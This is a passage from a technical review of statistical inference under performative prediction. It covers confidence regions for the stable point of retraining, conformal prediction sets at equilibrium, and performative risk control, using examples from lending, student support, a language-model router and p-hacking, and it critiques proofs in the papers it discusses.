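With these estimates the bank can construct a region (an interval if there is one parameter) that contains θₜ about 95% of the time in large samples. But θₜ is where ideal retraining would be after t rounds, which is still some distance from the stable point θ_PS. By the contraction theorem, that distance is at most Bρᵗ, where B is any upper bound on the distance from θ₀ to θ_PS. Extending the region by Bρᵗ in every direction makes it cover θ_PS with at least the same probability.

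The bank can find B without knowing the stable point. The average gradient on D(θ_PS) is zero at θ_PS, and strong convexity makes its norm grow by at least μ per unit of distance. The distance from θ₀ to θ_PS is therefore at most the largest possible gradient norm at θ₀ divided by μ, and the bank can use this bound as B. The widening shrinks geometrically with each round, while the region's width is of order 1/√n, so after enough rounds the widening is small compared with the width.

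### A simulated lender

In Gao and colleagues' first experiment, higher predicted risk leads to higher interest rates, which drive away safe borrowers. Each borrower has a risk score x between 0 and 1 and defaults with a probability that rises with x from 27% to 73%. Deployment changes only the mix of borrowers, and the share from a high-risk group is a(θ) = 0.8σ(κ(θ − b)), where σ is the logistic function. The lender predicts default with probability σ(θx), starts from θ₀ = 1 and refits with a quadratic penalty on θ.

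The researchers ran the whole loop 10,000 times with weak feedback (κ = 1, b = 0, 2,000 loans per round) and 10,000 times with strong feedback (κ = 80, b = 0.05, 10,000 loans per round). They compared three 95% confidence regions. The first comes from a single fit to the initial data. The second retrains and widens, using only the textbook covariance of the current round. The third adds the inherited term. They reported results at the first round in which the bound on the remaining distance fell below 0.001. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each region contained the stable point, for the lender and two other experiments.

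| Setting | Size of ∇G | Round reported | One-step fit | Per-round covariance | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender, weak feedback | 0.008 | 6 | 81.98 | 95.23 | 95.24 |
| Lender, strong feedback | 0.572 | 20 | 4.43 | 92.11 | 96.60 |
| Student support | 0.131 | 24 | 80.35 | 96.42 | 96.58 |
| Language-model router | 0.066 | 55 | 84.86 | 98.60 | 98.61 |

The one-step interval covers its own target, θ₁, about 95% of the time in every setting. But θ₁ is not the stable point, so more data lower the interval's coverage of the stable point by narrowing the interval around θ₁. The fall from 82% to 4% is therefore partly due to sample size. In the weak case, 82% coverage implies that the stable point lies about one standard error from θ₁. With 10,000 loans instead of 2,000, it would lie 2.3 standard errors away, and coverage would be about 36%.

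A short calculation reproduces the per-round interval's coverage. Near the stable point the slope of the refit is 0.572, so the variance settles where V = 0.572²V + Σ, which gives V = Σ/(1 − 0.327), or about 1.49Σ. Taking the square root, the true standard error is 1.22 times the one that the per-round method calculates. The interval therefore extends only 1.61 true standard errors each way instead of 1.96, which gives 89.2% coverage under a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues report that the interval covered θₜ in 88.77% of runs, and chance can explain the difference. The same calculation gives 94% coverage for a slope of 0.3 and 61% for a slope of 0.9.

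The per-round interval covers the stable point more often, 92.11% of the time, only because the widening makes up some of the missing width. The widening in this experiment is 6ρᵗ, although the general formula for B would allow 2ρᵗ. With more rounds, the widening would shrink toward zero, and coverage of the stable point would also drop to about 89%.

The strong-feedback case favours the full method because the function fitted to the score had the correct form, a constant plus a multiple of the true score, which left only two coefficients to estimate. No real lender would know that form. With a polynomial of degree 12 in x instead, coverage of θₜ was 93.2% to 93.7%, against 94.67% with the correct form, and extra data did not close the gap. This is still far better than ignoring the inherited term. The method need not require much data, since 1,000 cases from each of the current and perturbed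 models gave nearly the same coverage as 100,000 when the form was correct.

The lender's other advantage is its contraction factor. The formula ρ = εβ/μ, with the researchers' constants for the weak case scaled up to κ = 80, gives about 14.7, far too large to guarantee anything. They instead computed the maximum slope of G from the simulation's known equations and got 0.633. A real bank doesn't have such equations. It can estimate ∇G only near the models it has deployed, but the widening requires a bound that holds everywhere between θ₀ and the stable point.

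The reaction is also extreme. Raising θ from 0.05 to 0.06 changes no borrower's predicted default probability by more than a quarter of a percentage point, yet it increases the high-risk share from 40% to 55%. The experiment shows that inherited uncertainty can make an interval unreliable, but it gives little evidence of how often real feedback is strong enough to do so.

### Students and a router

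The other two experiments use real data and have much weaker feedback. One builds on the Learning Mindset dataset of 10,391 students, some of whom took part in a programme that encourages them to see ability as something they can develop. A model with four parameters predicts whether a student will reach an achievement threshold, and students with lower predictions are more likely to get the programme. A neural network, fitted to 2,000 of the records and then frozen, generates the outcomes with and without the programme. Each round has 2,000 new students.

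The designers can calculate the score exactly, without perturbations. The probability of a record is the probability of the student's profile, times the probability of support given the profile, times the probability of the outcome given both. Only the second factor depends on the deployed model, and the designers wrote the rule that sets it. Any deployer whose model affects people only through its own recorded, randomized decisions could also calculate the score exactly.

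In the router experiment, a router chooses whether a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answers a question in fast or slow mode. The questions come from GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. For each question, the router picks a mode at random five times, with probabilities that depend on the question, and collects five answers. An answer's utility is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, minus 0.1 per thousand tokens generated. The mode of the answer with the highest utility becomes the training label, so the router learns from labels that its own choices helped to produce. A question gets more weight in training when the best slow and fast answers differ more in utility, and no weight if all five answers came from one mode.

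Only the router's five parameters change during retraining, not the language model, and they stay close to the initial even split between modes. At the stable point the router sends 56% of the mathematics questions and 50% of the others to the slow mode, and average utility rises from 0.483 to 0.500. With 10,000 questions per round, the one-step region covers this stable point 85% of the time. Adding the inherited term to the per-round region has little effect, as the recursion predicts, because a Jacobian of size 0.13 inflates the variance by less than 2% and one of 0.066 by less than 0.5%. In both experiments, retraining and widening account for almost all of the improvement over a single fit.

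### Using the data from every round

Each full refit uses only the current batch, so the previous batch matters only through its effect on the current one. Gao and colleagues also analyse retraining by one gradient step per round, which retains part of the old estimate. For the one-number bank with L = 0.5 and a step size of 0.5, this reduces the limiting variance from 1.33 to 0.57, but the remaining distance to the stable point shrinks by a quarter per round instead of a half. For the strong-feedback lender, gradient steps also gave a narrower interval for θₜ but took more rounds, with a width of 0.010 after 39 rounds compared with 0.014 after 20 rounds of full refitting.

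In an earlier paper, *Stochastic Approximation with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, Cutler, Díaz and Drusvyatskiy (2022) study a learner that repeatedly draws one case from the current distribution, takes a small gradient step and deploys the result. As the number of steps grows, the average of all the deployed models is approximately normal around the stable point itself, so no widening is needed. Its covariance is W⁻¹ΣW⁻ᵀ, where Σ here is the covariance of the gradient alone and W adds the effect of the moving distribution to the ordinary curvature of the loss. For the one-number bank, W is 1 − L, so with L = 0.5 the feedback quadruples the variance. Cutler and colleagues also prove that no other method can do better in the long run without stronger assumptions about how the data react. But the result requires a great many deployments, and the paper gives no method for estimating the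 covariance from data, which Li and colleagues set out to provide.

Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, prove a similar theorem for full refitting, with a covariance that accumulates over rounds. They also give conditions under which no regular estimator has a smaller covariance. Their theorem covers several learners as well as one. For example, if one bank tightens its lending rule and its rejected applicants apply to a competitor, each bank's data depend on both models.

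Labels are often scarce, since a loan may take years to default while applications arrive daily. Li and colleagues adapt prediction-powered inference, which fits partly to machine-made labels on a large unlabelled sample and uses the few real labels to correct their errors. This reduces the fresh error in each round but does not change the reaction ∇G. The gain depends on the quality of the machine-made labels. In the lender simulation, where the labeller predicted default for every risk score of at least 0.6, the method gave those labels a weight of only about 0.2, even with twenty unlabelled cases for each labelled one.

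### Conditions on the guarantee

All of these results are for large samples. They don't guarantee exact coverage with 2,000 loans, although the simulations suggest that 2,000 is enough for models with one to four parameters. They also hold for only one round at a time, so a bank that publishes a 95% interval after each of twenty rounds should expect about one of them to miss.

The theorem requires the density of every case to change smoothly with the deployed model. A hard credit-score cutoff breaks this condition if receiving a loan changes an applicant's chance of default, because the probability of default at a given score jumps when the cutoff passes that score. The student and router experiments avoid this problem because both assign treatments at random, with probabilities that vary smoothly.

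A confidence region for θ_PS also leaves the next outcome uncertain. For the one-number bank with L = 0.5 and 10,000 loans per round, the interval for the stable forecast eventually extends about 0.023 each way, while an interval that covers the loss on a single loan 95% of the time must extend 1.96 each way. Mahrous and Di Pietro study sets that should contain the next outcome once the system has reached its stable point.

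## Prediction sets that hold at the stable point

A bank that expects its model to settle after a few more rounds may want prediction sets that will be right once it has settled. Mahrous and Di Pietro call this *equilibrium-valid coverage*: the sets contain the next outcome with probability at least 1 − α when the cases come from the distribution that the stable model causes,

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α for (X, Y) ∼ D(θ_PS).

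Failure is measured by the *excess miscoverage*, the amount by which the probability of a miss exceeds α. If α = 0.1 and the sets miss 13% of outcomes, the excess is 3 percentage points. Sets must also be informative, meaning they leave out at least one outcome, because a set that contains every possible outcome never misses. Two related methods have other targets. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) limits the expected loss at each retraining step, and *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) builds sets for the population's worst response.

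### The transfer theorem

Let θ̂ be the model that the bank has deployed, at a distance d from θ_PS. The bank fixes θ̂, collects fresh cases under it and uses them for split conformal calibration. The transfer theorem guarantees that the resulting sets cover the outcome at the stable point with probability at least

1 − α − Ld,

where L is the sensitivity in total variation. The proof has two steps.

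1. The calibration cases and the next borrower all come from D(θ̂), and the bank fixed θ̂ before it saw any of them. Split conformal prediction therefore covers with probability at least 1 − α under D(θ̂).
2. For any given calibration sample, "the set contains the outcome" is an event. Its probability under D(θ_PS) differs from its probability under D(θ̂) by at most the total variation distance between the two, which is at most Ld. This holds for every calibration sample, and so it holds on average.

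In the earlier lending example, moving the cutoff from 0.60 to 0.62 changed the probability of any event by at most 0.005. If 0.60 is the stable cutoff and the bank calibrates 90% prediction sets at 0.62, those sets would cover at least 89.5% of outcomes at 0.60.

The second step has a precedent in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022), which used total variation distances to bound the loss of coverage when data are not exchangeable. Mahrous and Di Pietro add the link to retraining, so any proof that a procedure gets close to the stable point also implies a result about coverage.

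The total variation bound is often pessimistic because it counts every change in the data, while a conformal set depends on each case only through its score. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. In one of the paper's examples, the total variation bound guarantees nothing, while the new bound still yields an interval with 90% coverage in large samples.

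For the bank that forecasts its average loss with one number, coverage falls only slightly. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and the forecast is 0.5 away from the stable one. With a total variation sensitivity of 0.2, the transfer theorem guarantees at least 80% coverage at the stable point, and actual coverage is 87%. A small shift in the mean produces more misses on one side of the interval and fewer on the other, and these changes nearly cancel.

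The theorem is about sets built for θ̂ when borrowers react to θ_PS. This situation would arise if a bank calibrated its sets now, then switched to the stable model but kept the old sets. A bank that keeps using θ̂ never faces it, and the first step of the proof already gives that bank what it needs.

### Freezing the model

That first step does not involve L. A bank can stop retraining at any model, collect new cases under it, and calibrate on them. Its prediction sets will then cover at least 1 − α of the outcomes that this model causes, however strong the feedback is.

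Retraining diverges for the one-number bank with a = 0.3 and a slope of 1.5. If the bank freezes its forecast at 0, losses average 0.3, and calibration on a large sample gives the interval 0 ± 1.72, which contains 90% of them. If it freezes the forecast at 1, losses average 1.8 and the interval is 1 ± 2.09, also with 90% coverage. The second interval is wider because that forecast is further from the average loss it causes. A frozen model's prediction sets are valid even if the model is bad, though they will then be wide.

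The second step of the proof does not need weak feedback either. Mahrous and Di Pietro state the theorem for L below 1 but never use the restriction. In the example, the stable forecast is −0.6. The loss distributions at 0 and at −0.6 are 0.35 apart in total variation, so the interval 0 ± 1.72 must cover at least 55% of losses at the stable point. It actually covers 86%. The bank can't calculate either figure because it doesn't know where the stable point is.

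Calibrating a frozen model on fresh data works only if the bank does not use the new intervals to change its lending, and borrowers have finished reacting to the model before the bank collects the data. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, point out that groups learn about a new classifier and adapt to it at different rates, so the data may keep shifting while the model stays the same.

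Suppose the bank freezes a forecast of 0.5 when losses average 0.5, and immediately calibrates its prediction interval to 0.5 ± 1.645. If borrowers then adjust slowly until losses average 1.5, coverage falls from 90% to 74%. Recalibrating after the adjustment would restore 90% coverage, but this assumes that the adjustment ends. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) treats a more general case, in which the data may depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models, so no waiting period ensures that the next borrowers will resemble the last ones.

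### The threshold at L = 1

The hard part is guaranteeing coverage at a stable point that the bank has not reached. Mahrous and Di Pietro claim to prove that when L is 1 or more, no procedure can guarantee, for any number of samples n, both equilibrium-valid coverage and informative sets in every L-sensitive environment that has a stable point.

The proof uses a bank that forecasts the probability of default with a single number θ between 0 and 1, under squared loss, and knows nothing else about its borrowers. It might be in either of two environments:

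- In the upward environment, the actual probability of default is θ + h, with a ceiling of 1 − h.
- In the downward environment, it is θ − h, with a floor of h.

Here h is a tiny number. In the upward environment, each refit raises the forecast by h until it reaches the only stable point, 1 − h. Almost everyone defaults there, so the only informative prediction set with 90% coverage is "default". In the downward environment, the forecast falls to a stable point at h, where almost nobody defaults, so the only such set is "repaid".

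The bank can learn which environment it is in only by lending. The two default probabilities differ by at most 2h, whatever forecast the bank deploys. With h = 0.05/n, the expected number of defaults over all n loans differs by at most 0.1. The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how well data can separate two distributions, to bound the total evidence at about 0.2, however the bank chooses its forecasts. So any rule for telling the environments apart is wrong at least a third of the time in one of them.

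The argument depends on letting h shrink as n grows. For a fixed h, the bank can learn which environment it is in. If h = 0.001 and the bank deploys a forecast of 0.002, borrowers default with probability 0.003 in the upward environment and 0.001 in the downward one, so ten thousand loans produce about 30 defaults or about 10. The theorem shows that no single sample size is enough for every environment. Mahrous and Di Pietro advise reducing L rather than enlarging the sample, which is sensible if the bank wants a guarantee in advance, but more data can still help a particular bank.

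The statement also does not distinguish L below 1 from L above 1. Suppose every borrower defaults with probability ½, whatever the bank forecasts. The sensitivity is then 0, but no informative set covers 90% of outcomes. So, for any L, no method can guarantee both 90% coverage and informative sets over a class that includes this environment.

The comparison makes sense only among environments whose stable distribution permits an informative valid set, which includes both the upward and the downward one. Among these, the effect of mistaking one environment for another does change when the slope reaches 1. If the default probability responds to the forecast with a slope of at most L < 1, two environments that differ by at most 2h at every forecast have stable points at most 2h/(1 − L) apart, so mistaking one for the other does little harm when h is small. With a slope of 1, the stable points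 can be at opposite ends of the range no matter how small h is.

This fact concerns the slope, which equals L only on a suitable scale. L is measured per unit change in the model, so it depends on the bank's units. A cutoff with L = 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 has L = 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 100. The product Ld in the transfer theorem is the same on both scales, but the threshold changes with the scale.

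The one-number bank's sensitivity in total variation is only about 0.4 times its slope, so a slope of 1.5 gives L = 0.6. Since β equals μ for squared loss, the preprint's formula ρ = Lβ/μ also gives 0.6, which should guarantee that retraining converges, but it diverges. The formula comes from the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues, which measures sensitivity in Wasserstein distance. The two distances coincide for a yes-or-no outcome without features, but in general total variation cannot replace Wasserstein distance. The appendices do not resolve this doubt, which affects both algorithms described below.

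Mahrous and Di Pietro illustrate the threshold with two simulations. One uses the upward and downward environments with h = 0.5/n and n from 100 to 100,000. A run fails if it ends with a set of both outcomes or with too little coverage. All runs failed at n = 100 and from n = 5,000 upwards, but only about 74% failed at n = 500 and 89% at n = 1,000. This dip is more likely due to how their procedure splits its data than to the cause they give, which is that h is larger at small n and makes the environments easier to tell apart. Since nh is 0.5 at every n, the available evidence hardly changes, and every run failed at n = 100, where h was largest.

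The other simulation varies L from 0.7 to 1.2 with n = 300,000. The default probability is 0.05 + L(θ − 0.05) ± 0.01, kept between 0.01 and 0.99. As L approached 1 from below, coverage stayed near 90% only because the procedure returned both outcomes increasingly often. Much of this is due to where the stable points lie. In the version with the plus sign, the default probability at the stable point is 10% at L = 0.8, 15% at L = 0.9, 25% at L = 0.95 and 55% at L = 0.98. Whenever this probability is between 10% and 90%, only the set of both outcomes has 90% coverage, so even a bank that knew the environment perfectly would return it. At L = 1.02 and above, the version with the minus sign has three stable points, so equilibrium-valid coverage is not well defined until someone picks one of them.

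### The cost of feedback below the threshold

For L below 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro ask how much data the feedback costs. They again compare two environments, with default probabilities a + Lθ and a + δ + Lθ. At every forecast these differ by δ. The stable points are a/(1 − L) and (a + δ)/(1 − L), so their gap is δ/(1 − L). To detect a difference of δ between two default rates, a bank needs roughly 1/δ² loans. With n loans it cannot resolve differences much smaller than 1/√n, and this leaves an uncertainty of order

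1/((1 − L)√n)

about the default rate at the stable point. If 1 − α lies between the two stable default rates, the set "default" is valid in one environment and misses too often in the other. From this they conclude that the excess miscoverage of an informative procedure is at least of that order in the worst case.

For a fixed excess, the required sample size is then proportional to 1/(1 − L)², a factor they call the price of performativity. This is 4 times the ordinary sample size at L = 0.5, about 11 times at L = 0.7 and 100 times at L = 0.9.

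A result from Cutler and colleagues independently supports the view that this factor reflects the difficulty of locating the stable point. Their lower bound on the variance for the one-number bank grows by the same factor, 1/(1 − L)². They derive the bound for the parameter and make no claim about coverage.

The proof fails at the step from the parameter to coverage. To rule out trivial guarantees, Mahrous and Di Pietro consider only procedures whose sets are informative with probability at least τ at the stable point, and they claim the lower bound for every τ between 0 and 1. Suppose α = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, and a bank returns the set "default" with probability 5% and both outcomes otherwise. This procedure uses no data and misses at most 5% of the time in every environment, so its excess is zero and no positive lower bound can hold. The same construction, with the set "default" returned with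 probability τ, works for any τ up to α. It also satisfies the conditions of the impossibility theorem as stated if coverage there is an average over samples, as it is for split conformal prediction.

The error is in an appendix. Because the borrowers in the construction have no features, the proof assumes that a procedure returns an informative set either always or never. But the definition of τ averages over calibration samples, and a procedure may return an informative set for some samples and a set containing both outcomes for others, as split conformal prediction does. At L = 0, where nobody reacts to the model, the average coverage of split conformal prediction is at least 1 − α for every n, while the claimed lower bound is of order 1/√n.

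Requiring informative sets every time (τ = 1) does not help, because some borrowers default with probability ½. Any informative set misses half of these borrowers, which is 40 percentage points above the allowed miss rate at α = 0.1, and more data does not reduce this excess. The lower bound is then true but far too low, and the bank's algorithms cannot match it, since they would rightly return both outcomes for these borrowers. A sound version would probably have to exclude such environments and require informative sets with high probability in the rest. The amplification by 1/(1 − L) and its effect on the estimate of the stable point are correct. A minimax rate for coverage that holds for every τ remains unproved.

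### Two algorithms

Mahrous and Di Pietro give two procedures for getting close to the stable point, and both end by calibrating on fresh data collected under the final model. If retraining doesn't get close to the stable point, the bank loses the guarantee there, but its sets still cover 1 − α of the outcomes under the model it has deployed.

The *model-free* algorithm chooses from a finite list of models. It divides n cases into T + 1 equal batches, retrains T times and calibrates on the last batch, with T about log n / log(1/L). With 10,000 cases, L = 0.5 gives 14 rounds of retraining and batches of 666, while L = 0.9 gives 88 rounds and batches of 112. The stated excess is of order 1/((1 − L)^(3/2) √n), up to logarithmic factors. One factor of 1/(1 − L) comes from errors that accumulate over rounds, and the remaining 1/√(1 − L) comes from dividing the data into batches.

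The guarantee assumes that the loss is bounded, that L < 1, and that any model with nearly the lowest loss is close to the best one. The proof must show that each round shrinks the model's distance to the stable point by a factor L. The appendix proves this only near the stable point, where the best model on the list is the stable one. Further away, it states without proof that the loss falls by a constant amount each round.

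A small example shows that this can fail. Let the allowed forecasts of a default probability be 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and let the actual probability under forecast θ be 0.5 − 0.9(θ − 0.5), so that L = 0.9 and 0.5 is stable. A forecast of 0.4 causes a default rate of 0.59, and the closest allowed forecast is 0.6. That forecast causes a rate of 0.41, so the bank returns to 0.4 and alternates forever, even with unlimited data and with every stated assumption satisfied. The theorem therefore needs a further condition. A finer list would be enough for forecasts like these, because each refit is then off by at most half the spacing, and the forecasts end up within half the spacing divided by 1 − L of the stable point. With a spacing of 0.001, that distance is 0.005.

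The *parametric* algorithm is for models with continuous parameters and a smooth, strongly convex loss. It retrains in two halves with the same number of rounds. The first half removes the influence of the starting model, and the algorithm deploys the average of the models from the second half. With 10,000 cases and ρ = 0.5, each half has 14 rounds and each batch has 344 cases. The excess is of order 1/((1 − ρ)√n), which has the same form as the claimed lower bound when ρ is close to L.

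This proof also has a gap, but it is easy to close. The appendix treats each round's sampling error as independent of the path of later refits, although the error helps determine that path. Independence holds when the refit is a straight line, as for the one-number bank. In other cases, the recursion from the section on confidence regions is enough. If each round's error averages to zero for the model then in use, the mean squared distance V from the stable point satisfies Vₜ₊₁ ≤ ρ²Vₜ + σ²/m, where σ²/m is the variance of a refit on m cases. The limit of V is at most σ²/(m(1 − ρ²)). With the batch sizes above, this gives the stated rate for the last model alone, so the averaging is not needed. The zero-average assumption is exact for a sample mean but only approximate for most fitted models, and ρ must be the true contraction factor, not the one calculated from total variation.

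### What the experiments measured

Most of the experiments use the one-number bank with a = 0.3, the absolute error as the score, and a target of 90%. Each setting has 2,000 runs. Here, L is the slope.

With the parametric algorithm, slopes from 0 to 0.7 and samples from 50 to 100,000, the excess miscoverage fell roughly like 1/√n and was larger for larger slopes. Mahrous and Di Pietro then recorded n*, the smallest sample at which the excess was below 2 percentage points, and fitted a line:

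n* ≈ 107/(1 − L)² + 97,

with R² = 0.948. The constant weakens the predicted inflation at practical sample sizes.

| Slope L | 1/(1 − L)² | n* from the fitted line | Multiple of n* at L = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 204 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 525 | 2.6 |
| 0.7 | 11.1 | 1,286 | 6.3 |
| 0.9 (not tested) | 100 | 10,797 | 53 |

They tried only nine sample sizes, four of which (200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000) cover this range. Unless they interpolated, the eight fitted points can take only a few different values.

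In the first row, L = 0, so the data don't react and the average excess of a split conformal set is exactly zero for every n. A positive excess there means that the plotted quantity isn't the average in the theorems. It is most likely the mean shortfall per run, in which runs with too much coverage don't offset runs with too little. Small calibration samples produce such shortfalls even without feedback, and the shortfalls shrink like 1/√n.

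In this model, the coverage shortfall caused by feedback should shrink faster than 1/√n. Near the stable point, the shortfall is about 0.17 × L(2 − L)d², because extra misses on one side of the interval are nearly offset by fewer misses on the other. If d is of order 1/((1 − L)√n), the shortfall is of order 1/n. The required sample size still includes the factor 1/(1 − L)², but the simulation is poor evidence for the 1/√n rate in the lower bound.

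Another experiment tests whether the loss of coverage depends only on the product Ld, as the transfer theorem suggests. The researchers placed forecasts at distances of up to 2 from the stable one, for five slopes. For products up to 0.3, coverage at the different slopes differed by at most 3 percentage points and never fell below the bound. But the losses are small in this range, so 3 points is a large difference. In a direct calculation, coverage falls by 4 points with a slope of 0.1 and d = 2, but by 0.7 points with a slope of 0.9 and d = 0.2, although the products are 0.2 and 0.18. The loss therefore depends on more than the product, though the bound holds in both cases.

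The credit-scoring experiment uses the Kaggle data from the simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, with applicants who change their features in response to the model. The baseline is split conformal prediction calibrated on historical records from before applicants reacted. As manipulation became stronger, the baseline's coverage fell well below 90% while its intervals kept almost the same width. The parametric algorithm's coverage stayed near 90%, with clearly wider intervals. The preprint describes these results in text and plots but doesn't include a table of coverages or the settings needed to repeat the run.

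The comparison changes two things at once, because the parametric algorithm both retrains towards the stable point and calibrates on fresh data. Recalibrating the original model on fresh data would also have restored 90% coverage on the applicant population that model produces. The experiment shows that old calibration data are unsafe under feedback. Showing a benefit from reaching the stable point would require a third procedure that recalibrates without retraining, and a comparison of interval widths.

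Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend estimating L from pilot deployments, increasing the sample by at least 1/(1 − L)² if L is below 1, and otherwise weakening the effect of predictions on decisions. Estimating L is difficult because it is the largest response over all pairs of models, and a pilot tests only a few. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) also describes it as impractical to estimate total variation from samples without access to the densities. A bank can more easily deploy two nearby models, refit on the data from each, and divide the distance between the refits by the distance between the models. This ratio estimates the local slope of retraining, a unitless number that determines whether retraining settles near those models.

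## A threshold that people react to

A bank can recalibrate a frozen model on fresh data and regain 90% coverage if the new prediction sets don't change anyone's behaviour, but they often do. Suppose the bank holds a reserve against each loan equal to the upper end of that loan's prediction interval. Loan officers who see a large reserve may feel free to choose riskier borrowers, and losses then rise towards the reserve. The safety margin that a self-driving car keeps around pedestrians raises the same problem.

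Split conformal prediction sets its threshold q to the (1 − α)-quantile of past scores. If people react to q, the right threshold has to satisfy

q = the (1 − α)-quantile of the scores that q causes.

This is a fixed point of the calibration step. Whether it exists is a separate question from whether the model has a stable point, and it matters even if the bank never refits the model.

### A reserve that loan officers use up

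Suppose a bank's reserve for a loan is its forecast of the loss plus a margin q, and the loan's score is the actual loss minus the forecast, all in thousands of dollars. Each extra $1,000 of reserve raises the average loss by $500, so scores follow N(0.5q, 1). If nobody reacted to the reserve, scores would follow N(0, 1) and the 90% threshold would be 1.28. With the reaction, the 90% quantile of the scores is 0.5q + 1.28, and setting this equal to q gives q = 2.56. The margin has to double even though the spread of losses is unchanged.

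A threshold q covers a share Φ(0.5q) of the losses it causes, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The table shows the results for a bank that recalibrates on unlimited data after every deployment, from two starting points.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, low start | 1.28 | 1.92 | 2.24 | 2.40 | 2.48 |
| Coverage | 74% | 83% | 87% | 89% | 89% |
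| Threshold, high start | 5.00 | 3.78 | 3.17 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Coverage | 99% | 97% | 94% | 92% | 91% |

Each threshold would cover exactly 90% of the losses that the previous threshold caused. From the low start, the thresholds rise toward 2.56, and each increase in the reserve causes larger losses than the calibration data contained, so coverage stays below 90% in every round. From the high start, they fall toward 2.56, and each cut in the reserve makes losses smaller, so coverage stays above 90% and every threshold is valid.

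If each extra unit of reserve raises the average loss by b units, the fixed point is 1.28/(1 − b). At b = 0.9 it is 12.8, ten times the naive threshold. At b = 1, every threshold covers 50% of losses, so none reaches the target coverage.

### A significance cutoff that allows for p-hacking

Scientific journals face a version of this problem. Researchers who want a statistically significant result can collect several samples and report the best one, a form of p-hacking. A journal could respond with a stricter cutoff, but researchers would then collect more samples. McCloskey and Michaillat (2020), in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, look for the cutoff that gives the stated error rate after researchers have adjusted to it.

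In McCloskey and Michaillat's model, a researcher keeps drawing new samples until one is significant or a random deadline arrives. Let p be the probability that one sample gives a false positive, and r the probability that the researcher finishes the next sample in time. A researcher who finishes at least one sample draws 1/(1 − r(1 − p)) samples on average, and the overall rate of false positives is p times that number. McCloskey and Michaillat estimate r from records of what happened to studies in the social and medical sciences. They find that p has to be about 1% for an overall rate of 5%. This raises the cutoff for a two-sided z-test from 1.96 to 2.57, and for a one-sided test from 1.65 to 2.31.

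These cutoffs imply that r is about 0.8. The classical one-sided cutoff would then produce a false positive rate of 21% instead of 5%, with researchers drawing 4.2 samples on average. If a journal corrected for this by dividing 5% by 4.2, researchers would draw 4.8 samples on average and the rate would be 5.7%. Correcting again, by dividing 5% by 4.8, would bring the rate to 5.03%. The rate approaches 5% from above, which is the unsafe side, as with the bank's low start, but much faster because the number of samples depends only weakly on the cutoff.

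The journal can skip the sequence and go straight to the fixed point only because the model describes the whole reaction. The new cutoff also keeps the error rate below 5% if researchers reuse data between attempts, so that their test statistics are positively dependent.

### Performative Risk Control

A bank seldom has a complete model of how people will react. *Performative Risk Control* requires only a limit on the size of the reaction. The method keeps the predictor fixed and adjusts a single threshold q, where a larger q is more cautious. The loss on any case must not increase with q, and it must be zero at some threshold q_safe. If the loss is 1 when a prediction set misses the outcome and 0 otherwise, an expected loss of at most α means coverage of at least 1 − α.

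Let R(q, q′) be the expected loss of threshold q′ on the data that q causes. The deployer wants R(q, q) ≤ α. The sensitivity condition limits how far the distribution of the loss can move, in Wasserstein distance, when the deployed threshold changes:

distance between the losses of q′ under D(q₁) and under D(q₂) ≤ ε_ℓ|q₁ − q₂|, for every q′.

R(q₁, q′) and R(q₂, q′) therefore differ by at most ε_ℓ|q₁ − q₂|. The condition is weaker than the one Perdomo and colleagues use, because it lets the data change a lot as long as the loss hardly changes. For the bank's reserve, ε_ℓ is 0.2, the slope (0.5) times the peak of the normal density (0.4).

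The algorithm works as follows:

1. Deploy q_safe.
2. Collect n new cases under the current threshold qₜ.
3. Find the smallest q for which

   average loss of q on these cases + c + g(qₜ − q) ≤ α.

Here c allows for sampling error, and g guards against the reaction. The deployer must set g to at least ε_ℓ.
4. If this q is lower than qₜ by more than a minimum step, deploy it and return to step 2. Otherwise stop, and keep the lower of the two thresholds.

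Suppose the algorithm lowers the threshold by s in some round. On the data already collected, the expected loss of the new threshold is at most α − gs, unless the sampling error exceeds c. Deploying the new threshold changes the data, which can add at most ε_ℓ s to the expected loss. The total is therefore at most α − (g − ε_ℓ)s, which is at most α.

The main theorem has three parts, which all hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Every threshold that the algorithm deploys has an expected loss of at most α on the data it causes. Each new threshold also has an expected loss of at most α on the data of the round before. And the final threshold's expected loss is at least α − Δα, so the method doesn't end up much more cautious than it needs to be. The deployer chooses the tolerance Δα, subject to

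Δα = 2g × (minimum step) + 2c.

The range of thresholds is finite, so the minimum step limits the number of rounds, and the method divides δ equally among the rounds that could occur. If n is too small for the chosen Δα, the method returns q_safe, which is valid but useless. As n grows, the deployer can shrink Δα at the rate (ln n)/√n.

This guarantee is stronger in one way than that of split conformal prediction, which holds only on average over calibration samples. Here, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss stays at or below α in every round.

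Mahrous and Di Pietro argue that controlling a scalar risk does not in general imply coverage. That is true for a general loss, but *Performative Risk Control* explicitly includes prediction sets and the loss that counts misses. Its theorem does not directly apply to that loss because of a technical condition. The loss must change continuously with q, while a miss switches between 0 and 1. The paper states without proof that the theory extends to such jumps, and its experiments replace the jump with a very steep ramp.

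### Why a cautious start is not enough

In the reserve example, recalibration from a threshold of 5 was valid in every round, even without a guard. This works only because losses fall when the reserve falls. Suppose instead that supervisors check loans with large reserves more strictly, so that each extra $1,000 of reserve lowers the average loss by $500. Scores then follow N(−0.5q, 1), and the fixed point is 0.85.

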